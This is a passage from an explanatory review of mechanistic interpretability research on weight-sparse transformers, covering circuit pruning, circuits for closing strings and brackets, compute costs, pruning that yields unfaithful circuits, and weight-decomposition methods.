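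They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The search learns an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, and holds those it switches off at their average values. It penalizes both errors and the number of parts left on. The size of a circuit is the number of non-zero weights that connect its parts.

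On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit for a task severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

### A circuit for closing strings

In one task, a Python string opens with either (" or (' and the model has to close it with the matching quote. The circuit amounts to this program:

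1. *is_quote* = positive if the token is (" or (', and about zero otherwise
2. *quote_type* = positive for (" and negative for ('
3. At the end of the string, select the position where *is_quote* is high.
4. Copy *quote_type* from that position.
5. Output a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

One neuron in the first MLP computes *is_quote* and another computes *quote_type*. A single attention head in a later layer uses *is_quote* as its key to select a position and copies *quote_type* from it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. It is as close to a written program as anything found in a language model so far, though Gao and colleagues chose simple-looking circuits to analyse by hand.

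The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Predicting failures from a circuit

Another circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, which gives a variable for nesting depth. A head in a later layer compares this average with a fixed threshold and makes the double bracket more likely if the average is higher.

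Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show two ways in which the method should fail:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | ] | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | ]] | Yes |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | ] | No |
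| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | ]] | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and confirmed them in the model. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the long-input problem because its threshold shrinks as the text grows.

This circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits other components with 1,217 more. A third attention layer repeats much of the counting, so Gao and colleagues removed it and scaled up the first count to compensate. In the more complex tasks, concepts still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. Sparse weights therefore considerably reduce the mixing of concepts across nodes but do not eliminate it,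 and some of the redundancy found in ordinary models remains.

### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training can arrange them in more ways. More training data improved predictions but usually made the circuits larger. The researchers could not keep the circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge.

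Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units provide about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. They hope instead to build sparse models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger dense models.

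Limiting activations instead of weights may require less extra compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only a few MLP neurons be active at a time, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for the loss in performance. But few active neurons do not guarantee few connections between them. One of the creators of the weight-sparse models explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they chose sparse weights as a simple way to ensure that no stray connections remain.

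### When pruning invents a circuit

A small circuit can do a task even if the full model does not use that circuit. Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

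In another test, the model had to refer back to the first of two people as "him" or "her". Drori pruned it using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite genders. On these sentences, a circuit can also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other gender. The full model could not have been relying on this method, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent when both people had the same gender. Yet many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. For example, one node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

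Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less accurate. The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to his criticism because it correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

### Can a person read a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They take one non-zero MLP weight, set it to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". Each rule then has to pass two checks:

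- **Recovery.** The weight is active only where the rule applies. This should undo at least 75 per cent of the damage from removing it everywhere.
- **Inverse.** The weight is active only where the rule does not apply. This should undo at most 25 per cent of the damage.

A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens fails automatically, since it would recover most of the effect just by covering so many tokens. Removing the weight for *import* and *from* raised the model's loss by 0.00042. Restoring it at those two words eliminated the entire increase, and restoring it everywhere else had no effect.

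The strictest version of the test requires a rule to keep working reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

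Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data. The sparse model has about six times the share of readable weights. This may be partly because single weights in dense models rarely have much effect, which makes any effect harder to describe. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights were readable.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this includes parameters that are zero, which make up about 99 per cent of Gao and colleagues' model. Most of the non-zero weights still have no reliable rule. Some may follow rules that the test can't express, since nearly all the rules refer to one token or its immediate neighbours. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters, without explaining what it computes.

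Single weights can still reveal more detail than neurons do. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones that respond to one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### A sparse model as a stand-in

Leading models will stay dense, so sparse models are most useful if they reveal how dense ones work. But a sparse model may do the same task differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about any replacement with a different architecture from the original, because the replacement can learn computations that the original could not represent.

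Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. Both tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights. However, this compares only outputs, and the modular addition networks gave identical answers using measurably different methods. The shared failure on long lists is stronger evidence, because a mistake that follows from a particular method is less likely to be a coincidence. But other ways of tracking depth could also fail on long lists.

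Gao and colleagues linked the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back, before every attention layer and MLP. During training, they also ran mixed models, with earlier layers from one model and later layers from the other, and trained the output to match the dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's variable for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a variable for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

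These edits show that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's output but, as with the parasitic carry, not how the model normally does the task. The dense model may therefore not compute quote type with two neurons and read it with one head. The results come from one variable in each of two tasks, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

### Making existing weights sparse

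Other methods start from the dense model's own weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a trained transformer some additional training that makes its attention sparse while preserving its original loss. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

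W ≈ AB.

This adds a layer of intermediate units between the inputs and the outputs. A column of A gives the few inputs a unit reads, and a row of B gives the few outputs it writes to. For example, if 100 inputs all connect to the same 100 outputs with equal weight, the original matrix needs 10,000 connections, but one intermediate unit can do the same with 200.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and found circuits with fewer connections than those from transcoders, which are learned MLP replacements like the ones Anthropic used to study Claude. Their method also needed less than 1 per cent as much data as transcoders. Every other matrix stayed dense, so they did not make a 27-billion-parameter model readable.

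GPT-2 small was the only model in which they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. The accumulated errors brought the loss to 3.90, and retraining the remaining non-zero values reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch, with about the same number of non-zero weights, reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text. Circuits from the two models were about equally good on two of the four tasks. On the other two, including identifying an indirect object, disabling the circuit had a clear effect only in the decomposed GPT-2 small.

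The comparison favours decomposition less than it appears to. About 68 per cent of the weights in each model were zero, a much smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the model trained from scratch had no limit on its activations. The retraining also rewarded predicting text well rather than matching GPT-2, so the decomposed model could have come to use different methods from GPT-2's. Yan and colleagues evaluate each circuit against the decomposed model, which would not reveal this change.

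### Splitting weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and does not require individual weights to be zero. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it mainly on toy models. In Bushnaq and colleagues' latest version, each part of a weight matrix measures how far the activations point in one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. The parts are trained so that they add up to the original weights and most are unnecessary for any given input.

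A part is unnecessary only if it can be removed, fully or partly, along with any combination of other unnecessary parts, without changing the network's output. If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit, so the method has to count both as necessary. The method searches for the most damaging combination of removals and trains the parts so that even this combination does little damage.

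Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. With only those parts active, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The outputs also diverged much further from the original model's when the search for harmful removals of parts ran longer. The difference was 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 steps of searching, and 40.2 after 320.

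The method can find operations that span several components. For example, one pair of parts makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the two parts greatly reduced that attention. Studying one head at a time would have split this operation into pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared two ways of finding a circuit. The simple method removes everything outside the circuit at once, while the strict one requires the circuit to survive harmful combinations of removals:

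| Prompt | Correct next token | Parts, simple method | Parts, strict method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 6 | 150 |
| The prince lost | his | 6 | 160 |
| < u , v | > | 14 | 158 |

The six parts for "her" don't fully explain the prediction, because they can promote the word but can't suppress everything else in the model that favours other words. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect a verb that a pronoun could follow. On their own, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But when the search could choose which of the other parts to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005.

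Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects many published circuits. It could also affect the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models, because Gao and colleagues' pruning holds everything outside the circuit fixed at once. Drori proposes repeating that comparison with a pruning method that finds more faithful circuits, to see whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller.
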